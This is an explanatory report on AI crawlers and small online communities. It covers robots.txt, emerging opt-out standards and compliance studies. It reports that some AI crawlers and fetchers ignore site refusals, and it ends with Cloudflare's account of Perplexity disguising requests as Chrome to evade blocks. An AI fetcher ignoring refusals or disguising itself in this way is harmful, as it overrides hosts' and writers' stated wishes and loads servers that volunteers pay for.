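# Consent and reciprocity between AI crawlers and small online communities

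## Small online communities and the crawlers that collect their writing

AI developers train their models on very large collections of text, much of it from the public web. Some of this text was written by unpaid members of small online communities, such as hobby forums, fan archives, independent wikis and volunteer databases, that run on small budgets. Developers and the firms that supply them collect the text with crawlers, which are programs that automatically visit web pages and follow the links on them. Copying content this way is usually called scraping.

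Crawlers are nearly as old as the web, and search engines, archives and researchers all depend on them. The trouble with AI crawlers is more recent. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, surveyed 43 institutions with online collections, such as museums and libraries. One respondent had noticed a surge in 2021, while several others saw nothing unusual until February or March 2025. Hosts (the people and organisations that run the sites) and members now complain that their writing was used in commercial products without anyone asking them, and that the collecting overloads servers that somebody has to pay for.

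### Who writes, who hosts and who pays

A hobby forum often depends on one enthusiast, who rents a server, installs the software and pays the bill, while members write the questions and answers. Zwielicht, in *Just some quick tips on blocking bots*, describes such a forum, whose rented server can handle moderate traffic but not 500 bots on top of the members and guests. The administrator of a forum about map projections, who posts as daan, once shut the whole site for a day to discourage AI bots. *Forum reduced availability* shows that one regular took the silence to mean that something had happened to daan. Forum members usually keep the copyright in their posts and give the host a licence to display them. The site's terms determine what else the licence allows.

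Fan archives hold stories and art that fans make about existing books, films and games. The best known, Archive of Our Own (AO3), belongs to a nonprofit, the Organization for Transformative Works. It relies on donations and sells neither advertising nor user data, according to AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ*, and volunteers do much of its work. The writers own what they add, but the characters often belong to a publisher or a studio. The Organization for Transformative Works (2025) holds that fanworks are legal under fair use, the American rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission.

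The writers and the host are more separate on an independent wiki. Weird Gloop (2026), a company owned by wiki enthusiasts, pays for the servers that host the Minecraft, Old School RuneScape and League of Legends wikis, among others. It credits the editors with creating the vast majority of the value, and it signs agreements that let a community leave and take its wiki with it. Editors typically keep their copyright but publish under an open licence, which lets anyone reuse the text on stated terms. A game's studio still owns the pictures from the game. These wikis are small in budget and staff, but they have tens of millions of page views.

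MusicBrainz, a database of recordings and artists, differs from the communities above because its volunteers contribute mostly facts. Its host, the California nonprofit MetaBrainz, relies on volunteers even for some of its system administration (MetaBrainz, 2024). The organisation gives data away under CC0, which waives copyright as far as the law allows, so anyone may use that data for any purpose without asking.

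### Four routes from a forum thread to an AI product

Suppose a member of the map forum asks which projection suits a map of Chile, and two others reply with formulas. The forum software stores the posts in a database. When a browser or a crawler requests the thread, the server looks up the posts, assembles a page and sends it. Servers often keep finished copies of popular pages in a cache, so the next request takes very little work. Human readers mostly want those popular pages. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, by Petrillo and Müller, explains from the experience of the foundation that hosts Wikipedia that crawlers request everything. Crawlers therefore more often reach pages that the server must build afresh, probably including an old thread about Chile.

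Forum posts reach a model most directly through a developer's own training crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot. The crawler requests every page it can find on the forum, including the Chile thread. The developer typically strips out the menus, discards duplicates and poor text, and adds the rest to the model's training data. Once a model has learned from the thread, nobody can simply delete the page from the model, and blocking the crawler affects only future material. Anthropic, for example, treats a block on ClaudeBot as a signal to leave a site's future material out of its training sets.

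A developer that crawls a site itself sends the server at least one request per page, potentially for the entire site, and decides how often to return. Where a site admits both GPTBot and OpenAI's search crawler, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes, which reduces the number of visits. Anthropic supports an instruction to pause between requests. But big companies do not always know what their own crawlers are collecting, and Petrillo and Müller report that several teams in one company may collect the same data. One collection in Weinberg's survey normally had about 500 visits a day, but about once a month that rose to some 10,000. Respondents attributed these spikes to scraping for training data.

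A developer can also get the thread from a public collection instead of crawling the forum. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, copies a sample of the web roughly every month and lets anyone download the result. Its crawler waits a few seconds between requests to the same site, slows down when the server returns errors, and generally takes a random selection of pages instead of the whole site, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, count 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, gathered in two weeks. That is an average of about 65 pages per domain. The crawler also gradually reduces its visits to pages that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026), so an inactive thread should get few repeat visits.

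This route probably puts the least load on the forum's server, which delivers the thread once, after which any number of developers can copy it from Common Crawl's storage. It is also hard to trace, because those later copies leave nothing in the forum's logs. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, which followed an investigation by The Atlantic, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the users. Common Crawl has called several claims in that investigation false and misleading, including the charge that it lied to publishers.

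Fan writers came across this route when a writing tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 turned out to use terms from the Omegaverse, an erotic fan-fiction trope whose vocabulary hardly occurs elsewhere, according to UBC Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI*. Vocabulary alone cannot establish which site a text came from, but the Organization for Transformative Works' *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* confirms that Common Crawl held data from AO3, and that the archive added code in December 2022 to request that Common Crawl not scrape it again.

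In 2025 an outsider using the name nyuuzyou posted about 12.6 million AO3 works on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. AO3 numbers its works, so the program that collected them did not need to follow links. nyuuzyou's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* gives the range as 1 to 63.2 million. If the program tried every number, the server had to answer about four requests in five that produced no public work. The news broke on 15 April. By 23 April the datasets had been deleted or disabled after takedown notices, but Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou* records that nyuuzyou had already uploaded them again.

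Other scrapers collect data for paying customers. TechSpot describes how Bright Data, a data-collection company, places software in smart-TV apps, fetches web pages through the viewers' home connections and sells the data to AI companies. Requests sent through this kind of service, called a residential proxy, look like ordinary visitors to the map forum. Some AI companies turned to proxies after sites began to block data-centre addresses, according to iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*. This scraping follows no schedule, and each new customer or dataset may mean another pass through the whole forum. The host cannot tell whether today's scraper is the same as last week's.

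The remaining route is a fetch prompted by a user's question. When someone asks ChatGPT how to map Chile and the assistant finds the thread, a program named ChatGPT-User opens it so that the assistant can use the replies in its answer. Anthropic's equivalent is Claude-User. These user-triggered fetchers open only one or a few pages at a time, but they do so immediately and may return whenever somebody asks something similar. Their traffic therefore depends on what people ask, and a useful thread might get many visits in a day while other threads get none. OpenAI warns that the rules in a site's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers where they may go, may not apply to ChatGPT-User's requests because a person started them, but Anthropic lets sites refuse Claude-User.

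### Bulk downloads

Requesting pages one at a time is a poor way to copy a database, so some hosts offer a bulk download, a complete copy of the site's data as files. The host prepares the files once, and the server does not have to build pages for anyone who downloads them.

MusicBrainz offers its data as a bulk download, but scrapers still load the site page by page. MetaBrainz's *We can't have nice things… because of AI scrapers* estimates that they would need hundreds of years to finish this way. Weird Gloop's account of the scrapers on its own wikis may help explain this behavior: they open the home page, follow every link, and do the same on each page they reach. The Old School RuneScape wiki has about 40,000 articles but at least a billion addresses, because every old revision and every editing screen has its own. A general-purpose crawler treats all sites alike, so a bulk download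 goes unused unless a person looks at the site and notices it. A company collecting from millions of sites may never assign anyone to do that.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, would like shared data providers so that each AI company doesn't have to scrape every website itself. Common Crawl already does part of that job. The idea is less attractive for a forum or a fan archive. A complete file of members' posts would reduce the load on the server, but it would also make the posts easier to train on, which some members object to.

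### What search engines gave in return

Hosts tolerated crawlers for decades because search engines sent them visitors. Sites let Google copy their pages into an index, and Google showed only a link and a line or two of text, so readers had to visit the site for the rest. Weird Gloop estimated in 2024 that roughly 85% of a wiki's traffic comes from Google. The copying was also light. Weinberg describes search crawlers as visiting a few times a month, whereas training crawlers arrive in swarms. AO3 limits large-scale scraping but does not object to Google's indexing.

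Neither side had signed a contract, but sites benefited from the exchange in several ways. A visit brings in money for a site with advertising. AO3 has no advertising, but a visitor there may leave a comment, donate or start to write. Petrillo and Müller describe the same process on Wikipedia, where some readers become contributors and contributors keep the articles up to date.

An assistant's answer can stop this process at the first step. The person who wanted to map Chile gets the formula and has no reason to open the forum, let alone register and post the finished map. Discourse (2026), which makes forum software, told its customers that some of a forum's readers are now AI agents, summarising for people who may never click through or become members. One reader of the announcement asked, "why should I let AI crawlers flood my server?"

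AI assistants can give something back to the sites they use by linking to them. OpenAI leaves sites that refuse its search crawler out of ChatGPT's search answers, so a host who blocks every crawler also gives up any visitors those links would bring. PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do* mentions "extreme" ratios, documented by the network company Cloudflare, between the pages that Anthropic's crawlers request and the visitors it refers. These ratios need some care, because training crawlers, the most demanding kind, would send hosts no visitors even if every answer in the assistant linked to a source.

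### Permission and cost

Whether a developer may use the writing is a separate question from who pays to deliver it, and Weinberg treats them separately. In 2019, for example, IBM released a dataset of a million faces from openly licensed photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Many of the people who had uploaded the pictures were surprised. In the debate that followed, people argued about whether an open licence amounts to consent to a use that nobody had foreseen, and said little about the load on Flickr's servers.

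MusicBrainz's host wants people to take its data for free, but crawlers still overload its servers and keep legitimate users out. Petrillo and Müller state the position of Wikipedia's host as "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not". Weinberg's survey of 43 institutions covered both openly licensed and restricted collections, and found that crawlers had knocked some offline. Thirty-nine of the institutions had seen traffic rise, and 27 of those attributed the rise at least partly to bots. The sample probably leans towards institutions with a problem to report, and the attribution rests largely on the staff's own judgement, so these numbers can't be used to estimate the share of all collections in trouble. The survey does establish that an open licence is no protection, and Weinberg observes that the bots did not appear to behave differently where legal restrictions applied.

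A remedy for one problem can therefore leave the other unsolved. If every developer took AO3's stories from Common Crawl, this would put little load on the archive's servers, but the writers still would not have consented. Likewise, daan might still have to shut the map forum for a day even if every member agreed to AI training.

A host knows how much traffic the server can handle and can set limits on its own authority, but permission to use the writing lies mostly with the members who hold the copyright. There may be thousands of them, and many may have left the site long ago. The Organization for Transformative Works has told the US Copyright Office that users should be able to opt out of AI training, which would allow use unless the writer objects. A commenter on its statement, azimuthal, asked for an opt-in instead, arguing that many of the writers do not know what is happening to their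 work and some have died.

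## How a site tells crawlers what they may take

The oldest way for a host to give crawlers instructions is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on the site. Websites have used it since 1994, and in 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a formal version as RFC 9309. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the file's original purpose was to reduce the load on servers. Many hosts now use it to refuse AI training, and it has become the usual way to give or withhold permission, though it is poorly suited to that purpose.

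### How a crawler reads the file

A crawler that follows the standard requests /robots.txt before it fetches anything else. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) explains what the server's possible replies mean. If the server sends the file, the crawler applies its rules. If the server replies that the file does not exist, or sends another reply in the 400 range, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. These replies include "403 Forbidden", so a firewall that blocks the request for the file has technically opened the whole site. Replies in the 500 range mean that the server has failed, and the crawler must treat everything as off limits. Well-behaved crawlers should therefore leave a forum alone while it is too overloaded to answer.

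The file consists of groups. Each group lists one or more user agents, which are the names programs give when they request pages, and then gives Allow and Disallow rules for addresses that begin in a certain way. The crawler looks for a group with its own name and follows only that one. If it finds none, it uses the group marked with an asterisk. When two rules match the same address, the crawler follows the longer one, or the Allow rule if they are the same length. It may request any address that no rule matches.

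Some files also contain a Crawl-delay line, which gives the number of seconds a crawler should wait between requests. It directly addresses the load that crawling puts on a site, but it isn't part of RFC 9309, and Liu and colleagues describe it as deprecated. Each crawler's operator decides whether to support it.

### A file for the map forum

Suppose the host of the map forum wants visits from search engines and from the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, but wants no AI training. Crawlers should also stay out of the members' profiles, except for the guides that some members publish there. The file might look like this:

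```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
Allow: /members/guides/
Crawl-delay: 10
```

The first group names OpenAI's GPTBot, and its single slash covers every address on the site, so GPTBot fetches no pages. Google's search crawler, Googlebot, has no group of its own, so it uses the one with the asterisk. It may fetch the thread about Chile, because no rule matches that address. It may not fetch /members/anna, but it may fetch /members/guides/chile, because the Allow rule is longer than the Disallow rule and so takes precedence. The Internet Archive's crawler follows the same rules as Googlebot.

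Mistakes are easy to make. If the host added a separate group that allowed Googlebot everywhere, Googlebot would ignore the asterisk group and could crawl every profile. Liu and colleagues found errors, such as paths without the opening slash, in about 1% of the files they studied. They also estimate that the software in one earlier study misread about a tenth of the files.

Googlebot collects pages both for search and for Google's AI models, so a site that blocked it would risk disappearing from Google's results. Google lets sites refuse some of the AI uses by listing Google-Extended in robots.txt. This may protect a site's writing, but it doesn't reduce the load on its server, because Google-Extended isn't a separate crawler and Googlebot keeps visiting as before.

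The host faces a harder choice with CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, because both researchers and AI developers use Common Crawl's collection. The host might be glad to help the researchers, but robots.txt only has rules about who may fetch a page, not what they may do with it afterwards. The host also can't use robots.txt to ask for credit or set any other condition.

The standard doesn't define "robot", so it is also unclear whether the file applies to user-triggered fetchers. Liu and colleagues note that Meta and Perplexity exempted their fetchers. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User obeyed the file when the researchers tested it in November 2024, but OpenAI now warns that the fetcher may ignore it. The file also has no identity check, so a scraper can call itself Googlebot and claim Googlebot's permissions.

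### Members who cannot edit the file

The host writes robots.txt, but the members own most of the writing. A member who objects to AI training, or who would like to see their formulas in a model, can only ask the host to set the rules that way. The host could close individual threads to crawlers, but a thread usually contains posts by several people. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, warn that a preference in robots.txt shows that it came from the server, but not whose wishes it represents. If someone copies a post to another site, the forum's rules don't apply there.

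Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists in a similar position who share their work online, two thirds of them professionals. More than 97% wanted some way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Of the 38 who had a personal website and already knew about the file, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how, and nine said they had no control over its contents. The researchers recruited through artists' own networks, so the exact percentages may not hold for artists in general.

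They then looked at 1,182 artists' websites, more than 78% of which used one of eight hosting services. Only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt freely, and none of the artists using it had done so. Squarespace had a simple button for refusing AI crawlers, which 49 of 293 customers had switched on. Carbonmade refused GPTBot and CCBot by default for all its customers, whether or not they knew about it.

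Forum members may well know less about robots.txt than these artists, most of whom worried about their jobs and had already taken other precautions. But forum members can usually write to the person who edits the file, which is harder for a customer of a large hosting service.

### A test of AI crawlers

Most of the artists who were new to robots.txt doubted that AI companies would respect it. To test this, Liu and colleagues set up two small websites, one with a robots.txt file that used an asterisk to disallow all crawlers and one that disallowed AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited uninvited in the six months from September 2024, and seven of them complied, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, fetched the file but did not follow it. ChatGPT-User visited once without requesting the file.

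The researchers also asked AI assistants to open the pages. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant obeyed robots.txt. Outside companies ran another 23 fetchers for apps in ChatGPT's store. Only one of those requested the file and respected it, and 20 never requested it.

The artists were thus too pessimistic about the big developers' training crawlers, though not about the smaller companies' fetchers. However, the test identified crawlers by their names and internet addresses, so it would have missed a scraper that posed as an ordinary browser.

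### Crawlers that nobody has named

A new crawler falls under the asterisk group, which in most files leaves nearly everything open. The host can refuse it by name only after learning that it exists. *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, an analysis of data that the HTTP Archive project collects from millions of websites, reports that almost 125,000 sites had rules for GPTBot in August 2023, the month OpenAI published the crawler's name and instructions for blocking it. By November, 578,000 sites had them. Less famous crawlers appeared in far fewer files, with ClaudeBot in 2,382 in December 2023 and PerplexityBot in 157 a month later.

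Even a published name may not help a host much. Meta's documentation lists a separate name for its user-triggered fetcher, but Liu and colleagues never saw that name in use. Meta appeared to use the same names to collect training data and to fetch pages for users, so a host could not refuse one without refusing the other.

Robots.txt already lets a host make crawling opt-in, by refusing all crawlers under the asterisk and then naming the search engines and archives that are welcome. Fewer than 2% of the popular sites that Liu and colleagues examined refused all crawlers in this way. The drawback is that a new search engine or a small research project stays shut out until the host hears of it, and a volunteer with a forum to run may never update the list.

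### Copies made before the refusal

A refusal applies only to future visits. By the time AO3 refused, Common Crawl already held some of its pages. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, looked for similar cases in CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images that its makers found through Common Crawl. They read the robots.txt files of the 50 domains that supplied the most images to an English-language sample of the dataset.

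In one study, 353,324 images came from servers whose robots.txt named CCBot. For 313,920 of those images, the file barred CCBot from the entire server. The study's discussion describes the roughly 353,000 as robots.txt files, but the table counts images, and the researchers retrieved only 81,273 files.

CCBot obeys robots.txt, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the refusals came after Common Crawl had copied the pages. This is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. Common Crawl copies the page where an image appears, but the image is often stored on another company's server with its own robots.txt. Some of these servers may have refused CCBot from the start.

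Either way, the refusal has little effect. CommonPool contains the images' addresses and captions but not the images, so anyone training on it must download them from the original servers. A rule against CCBot doesn't stop them, because their software doesn't use that name. The dataset had more than two million downloads by July 2025. A host who has withdrawn permission may still be paying to deliver the images to new users of the dataset.

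Text collections such as Common Crawl's contain forum posts, so a developer can train on them without seeing the forum's current robots.txt.

The company Spawning tried to solve part of this problem with ai.txt, a file that developers are supposed to check each time they download an image or other media. If a site owner changed their preference, the change could then apply to links collected years ago, though not to text already in a dataset. Lee and colleagues would prefer an opt-in, because many owners don't know that scraping and training happen at all.

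### The IETF's drafts and a shared opt-out

The IETF's AI Preferences working group has spent almost two years on a way to separate access from use. Its drafts would let a host put "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" in robots.txt or have its server send the same line with each page, as IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) illustrates. The map forum could then let every crawler fetch the Chile thread but ask all of them not to train on it, without listing them by name.

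The version that accompanies individual pages could also give members more of a say. Most pages on a fan archive have one author, so the archive's software could let each writer choose the setting for their own stories. A thread with ten authors would be harder, although the draft has a rule that one refusal of a use overrides any conflicting preferences.

Keller and Thomson's August 2026 revision defines two uses. AI training means changing the parameters of a model that generates content. Search means directing people to the original page with a link, and any excerpts must help them judge whether the page is relevant. Summaries don't count as search. According to AI観測ラボ's Japanese guide *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), by October the group was working with a third use, AI answers.

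None of this is final, because the group still has only drafts. It postponed its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, reports that the participants have nearly agreed on training and search but still argue about assistants using a page to answer a question. That use may matter most to a forum that is losing readers to such answers.

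At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced their support for a simpler proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, and promised to have it working by 2027. The proposal uses an ordinary robots.txt group, but names a purpose instead of a crawler in the User-agent line. A host could then refuse training by every participating developer at once, including through crawlers the host has never heard of. Many existing crawlers could read such a group sooner than they could read the IETF's new line. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft, but Cooper thinks it could become the standard in practice because of the companies behind it.

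The companies are handling the signal differently, according to *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026). At Google, it will also stop the Gemini assistant from using a site's pages to support its answers, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Microsoft will drop an older opt-out, based on the NoArchive and NoCache tags, on 1 March 2027. Hosts who used those tags will have to opt out again to stay protected. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* confirms that its existing controls will remain.

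Developers outside the group have not promised to follow the signal. The four that have joined may still crawl a site, because the signal covers only how content is used, as TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* explains. A host who wants less crawler traffic still needs the old rules.

### Content Signals, Really Simple Licensing and terms.txt

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, has its own version, called Content Signals. A Content-Signal line in robots.txt states separate preferences for search, AI training and AI input, which covers the use of a page in an assistant's reply, so it can already express the preference the IETF is still arguing about. Cloudflare can also add the line to files it manages for customers, and the preference in those files may be Cloudflare's default rather than a choice by the host, let alone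 the members. The format went to the IETF as an individual draft in October 2025 but remains one company's convention.

Really Simple Licensing is closer to a contract than the other formats. A line in robots.txt points to a second file with licence terms, which can include attribution or payment. A group of publishers and technology companies launched the format in September 2025, and version 1.0 appeared that December. As with the other formats, a crawler can ignore it.

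*terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), a newer proposal from an independent researcher, describes a file that gives each part of a site separate rules for search, AI agents, training, archives and research. With such a file, the map forum could finally say that it wants to allow search, archives and research but not training.

Chowdhury adds software that can enforce some of these rules on the host's own server. It relies on Web Bot Auth, another IETF project, in which crawlers sign their requests cryptographically so a site can verify who sent them. The server checks the signature and the stated purpose, then delivers the page or refuses. In Chowdhury's tests, this took less than a millisecond per request.

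The software can't verify the stated purpose or control what happens to a page after delivery. Unsigned scrapers can still read any page the host leaves public. As of September 2026, terms.txt was a preprint with a working prototype, and crawlers would have to adopt it before a forum could benefit.

### The objection from civil liberties

*The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026) sets out the Electronic Frontier Foundation's fear that standards like these could close the open web. Journalists scrape public pages to investigate discrimination, the Internet Archive preserves them, and some tools for people with disabilities depend on automated access. If preference signals became legally binding in some countries, website operators could veto all of these uses. Noble accepts that AI bots can slow sites down or knock them offline, and that some sites can't afford better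 equipment, but doesn't think restrictive standards are the answer.

Noble considers Web Bot Auth even more dangerous. Protecting sites from overload is a good aim, but once a site can verify every bot, it can also admit only those on an approved list and charge them for access. Researchers, archivists and startups that couldn't pay would lose access.

Under Keller and Thomson's drafts, anyone who receives a preference can choose whether to follow it, and exceptions to copyright still apply. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) even listed people who might have good reason to disregard a preference, such as those working in accessibility, education or cultural heritage. The August 2026 revision drops these examples, which gives the EFF some grounds for concern.

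Supporters can also argue that more precise signals would help archives. Chowdhury notes that publishers who want to keep out training crawlers often block archives and researchers too, because robots.txt rules can't be set by purpose. A refusal under the IETF's definition of training would not apply to an archive that only preserves pages, or to a journalist's scraper.

Much depends on whether the preferences stay voluntary. Most of the largest American and European developers have already agreed to follow machine-readable preferences under an EU code of practice, according to Cooper. But that commitment concerns AI companies, and refusing only training seems unlikely to do much harm to the uses Noble wants to protect. The objection to Web Bot Auth is harder to answer. A host with an overloaded server has good reason to want proof of who is visiting, but the same proof makes it easy to turn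 away a small archive that isn't on the list of allowed visitors.

### How many sites state a preference

Nearly every site has a robots.txt file, but few mention AI crawlers. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* found a file on 94% of about 12.9 million sites in July 2025. Almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites had rules for GPTBot. Across the whole sample, the best-known AI crawlers appeared in the files of just over 560,000 sites, or about 4%. The sample includes many less popular sites but doesn't separate forums or wikis from small shops and company pages.

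Liu and colleagues studied 40,455 sites that had stayed popular for two years, a criterion that excludes most small communities. By October 2024, between 12% and 14% of the most popular sites refused at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 8% to 10% of the rest.

The most recent figures come from Mehri and colleagues, who read the files of 569 startups' websites on 7 October 2026. About 18% named an AI crawler, 3.2% blocked a training crawler and 4.6% had a Content-Signal line. These companies want people to find them and have little reason to protect their marketing pages, so the figures are weak evidence of what a fan archive would do.

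None of the three samples shows how many small communities refuse AI training. A community without a rule against AI crawlers hasn't necessarily agreed to training, since the host may never have heard of the crawlers. Where a rule exists, the community may not have chosen it, because services such as Squarespace and Cloudflare can write rules for their customers.

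## Whether crawlers obey, and who sends the anonymous ones

A host can read the server's log to check whether crawlers follow robots.txt. The log records the time of each request, the page requested, the user agent and the IP address. This works for crawlers that give their real names, but much of the traffic that reaches small communities comes under a false name or none, and the host has to guess who sent it.

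### The Duke University experiment

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt on their own university's websites. They studied 40 days of logs from 36 sites, which included 130 bots that identified themselves. On one busy site, they also tried four increasingly strict robots.txt files for two weeks each. The first restricted very little and served as a baseline. The second set a 30-second delay between requests, the third opened only one section of the site, and the fourth banned crawlers altogether.

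The researchers gave each bot a compliance ratio from 0 to 1, the share of its requests that followed the rule. Under the second file, a request was compliant if it came at least 30 seconds after the bot's previous one. Under the third, it had to be for the permitted section. The full ban allowed bots to fetch only robots.txt, so the ratio was the share of a bot's requests that were for robots.txt.

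Suppose the map forum bans all crawlers, and an invented program called AtlasBot leaves these lines in the log:

```
10:00:00  AtlasBot  /robots.txt
10:00:05  AtlasBot  /threads/chile
10:00:50  AtlasBot  /threads/peru
10:00:52  AtlasBot  /members/anna
10:01:40  AtlasBot  /robots.txt
```

Two of the five requests are for robots.txt, so AtlasBot scores 2/5, or 0.4. It fetched the ban and took three pages anyway.

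In the first version of the study, from May 2025, GPTBot and ClaudeBot both scored 1.000 under the full ban, meaning they requested only robots.txt. PerplexityBot, which gathers pages for the AI search engine Perplexity, scored 0.202, so about four in five of its requests broke the ban. ByteDance's Bytespider scored 0.028. Headless browsers, which a program operates without a screen, scored 0.011 as a category. Kim and colleagues presented the study at the ACM Internet Measurement Conference that October.

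Bots were less likely to comply as robots.txt files became stricter. Some operators may accept small inconveniences but not the loss of the whole site. The way compliance was measured may also explain part of the drop, because a bot that happens to work slowly satisfies a 30-second delay without reading the file. AI search crawlers as a group rarely checked robots.txt, so a host who changed the rules could not count on them to read the new ones.

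### Limits of the experiment

The perfect scores are hard to attribute to error, since most of the possible errors would have lowered them. GPTBot and ClaudeBot also obeyed in the smaller test by Liu and colleagues, and Bytespider disobeyed in both tests.

Scores below 1 are harder to interpret, because the full-ban ratio depends on how often a bot checks robots.txt. If AtlasBot had taken the same three pages but fetched the file 20 times, its score would have been 0.87 instead of 0.4. A crawler that took four pages and checked once would score 0.2, and so would one that took 4,000 pages and checked 1,000 times. A host therefore can't work out from PerplexityBot's score how many pages the bot took, or conclude that it was seven times as obedient as Bytespider.

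The standard also lets a crawler use a saved copy of robots.txt for up to a day, so some requests at the start of the ban may have complied with the previous file. Over two weeks, this should matter little for a bot that visits steadily.

Anyone can name a scraper PerplexityBot, and its requests are then attributed to the real crawler. Kim and colleagues looked for impostors by checking which networks each bot's requests came from. If nearly all of a bot's traffic comes from one network, a few requests from elsewhere look suspicious. This check misses an impostor that rents servers from the same cloud company as the real crawler.

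Another weakness is that the researchers tried the robots.txt files one after another on a single site. A crawler might have changed its behavior between the second week and the seventh for unrelated reasons, such as new software or the end of a large crawl. Giving different files to similar sites at the same time would have helped to rule this out. A busy university site is also an unusual place for a test. It probably attracts more crawlers than a map forum does, and some of them may treat a small site with less care.

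### Fetchers that open a page for a user

The experiment covered bots of every kind, but companies disagree about whether robots.txt should apply to user-triggered fetchers. PPC Land (2026) compares their positions. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed its statement that ChatGPT-User follows the file, and it now warns that the rules may not apply. Perplexity takes the same position on Perplexity-User. Google added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers in March 2026, and says in its documentation that these fetchers generally ignore robots.txt because a person requested the page. Anthropic says that all three of its bots, including Claude-User, follow the file.

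The case for an exemption is strongest when someone pastes the address of the Chile thread into an assistant and asks for a summary. The assistant opens a page that the person could have opened in a browser, and browsers have never consulted robots.txt. A host who refuses the assistant in effect decides what software people may read with. That would hurt a blind member who relies on an assistant to get through a badly laid out forum.

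The case is weaker when the person only asks how to map Chile. The assistant then chooses the pages itself, and it may open several that the person has never heard of. This is much closer to what a search engine does, except that the person may never visit the forum. A reasonable rule would exempt pasted links and apply robots.txt to open questions, but a host can't enforce it because both kinds of request arrive under the name ChatGPT-User.

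Under OpenAI's policy, a host who refuses both the company's search crawler and its ChatGPT-User fetcher gives up a place in ChatGPT's search answers, but the fetcher may still visit.

### TollBit's measurements

The most recent figures on these fetchers come from TollBit, a company that helps publishers monitor bots and charge them for access. Publishers have more reason to buy its services if bots ignore robots.txt, so its choice of what to count deserves attention.

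TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from the 3.3% TollBit reported at the end of 2024. PPC Land reports that in the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached disallowed addresses. This last figure seems to be a share of fetchers, not requests, so the three figures don't show a trend.

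ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and a bot called Youbot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt. ChatGPT-User did so on the most sites, but more sites refuse it than any other fetcher. Only 9% of European sites refuse Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America, so there are few European sites where it could break a rule. The number of sites refusing each fetcher explains some of the difference in the totals, but not why ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the sites that refused it.

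ChatGPT-User obeyed in tests run before OpenAI changed its documentation, the latest by Cloudflare in August 2025. The 2026 figures fit that change, but TollBit's sites and methods differ too much from those of the earlier tests to prove that the fetcher's behavior changed when the policy did.

TollBit counts any request for a disallowed address as a violation, whatever the operator has promised. This count is right for a host who wants to know whether a rule works. It is less suitable for judging OpenAI's honesty, because the company had already warned that ChatGPT-User might not follow the rule.

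Known Agents, a service that helps sites write their robots.txt files, puts AI bots' compliance far higher, at 97.8%, in its *Robots.txt Analysis for nzherald.co.nz*. Its *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard* accuses companies that sell bot blocking of selective framing, but Known Agents has an interest too, since its service would be of little use if bots ignored robots.txt. The companies may disagree partly because Known Agents bases its defence of robots.txt on data scrapers and data providers, while TollBit's 2026 figure is about fetchers, whose operators often claim an exemption.

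### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

A company can also ignore a refusal by disguising its requests. In August 2025, Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of doing this. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they had refused both of its bots in robots.txt and blocked them with a firewall.

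Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all crawlers from them and asked Perplexity what they contained. Perplexity answered with details from the pages. When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests came instead from a program disguised as Chrome on a Mac, using addresses outside the ranges that Perplexity publishes. Cloudflare estimated that this program made 3 to 6 million requests a day across its network. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began to block the disguised traffic.

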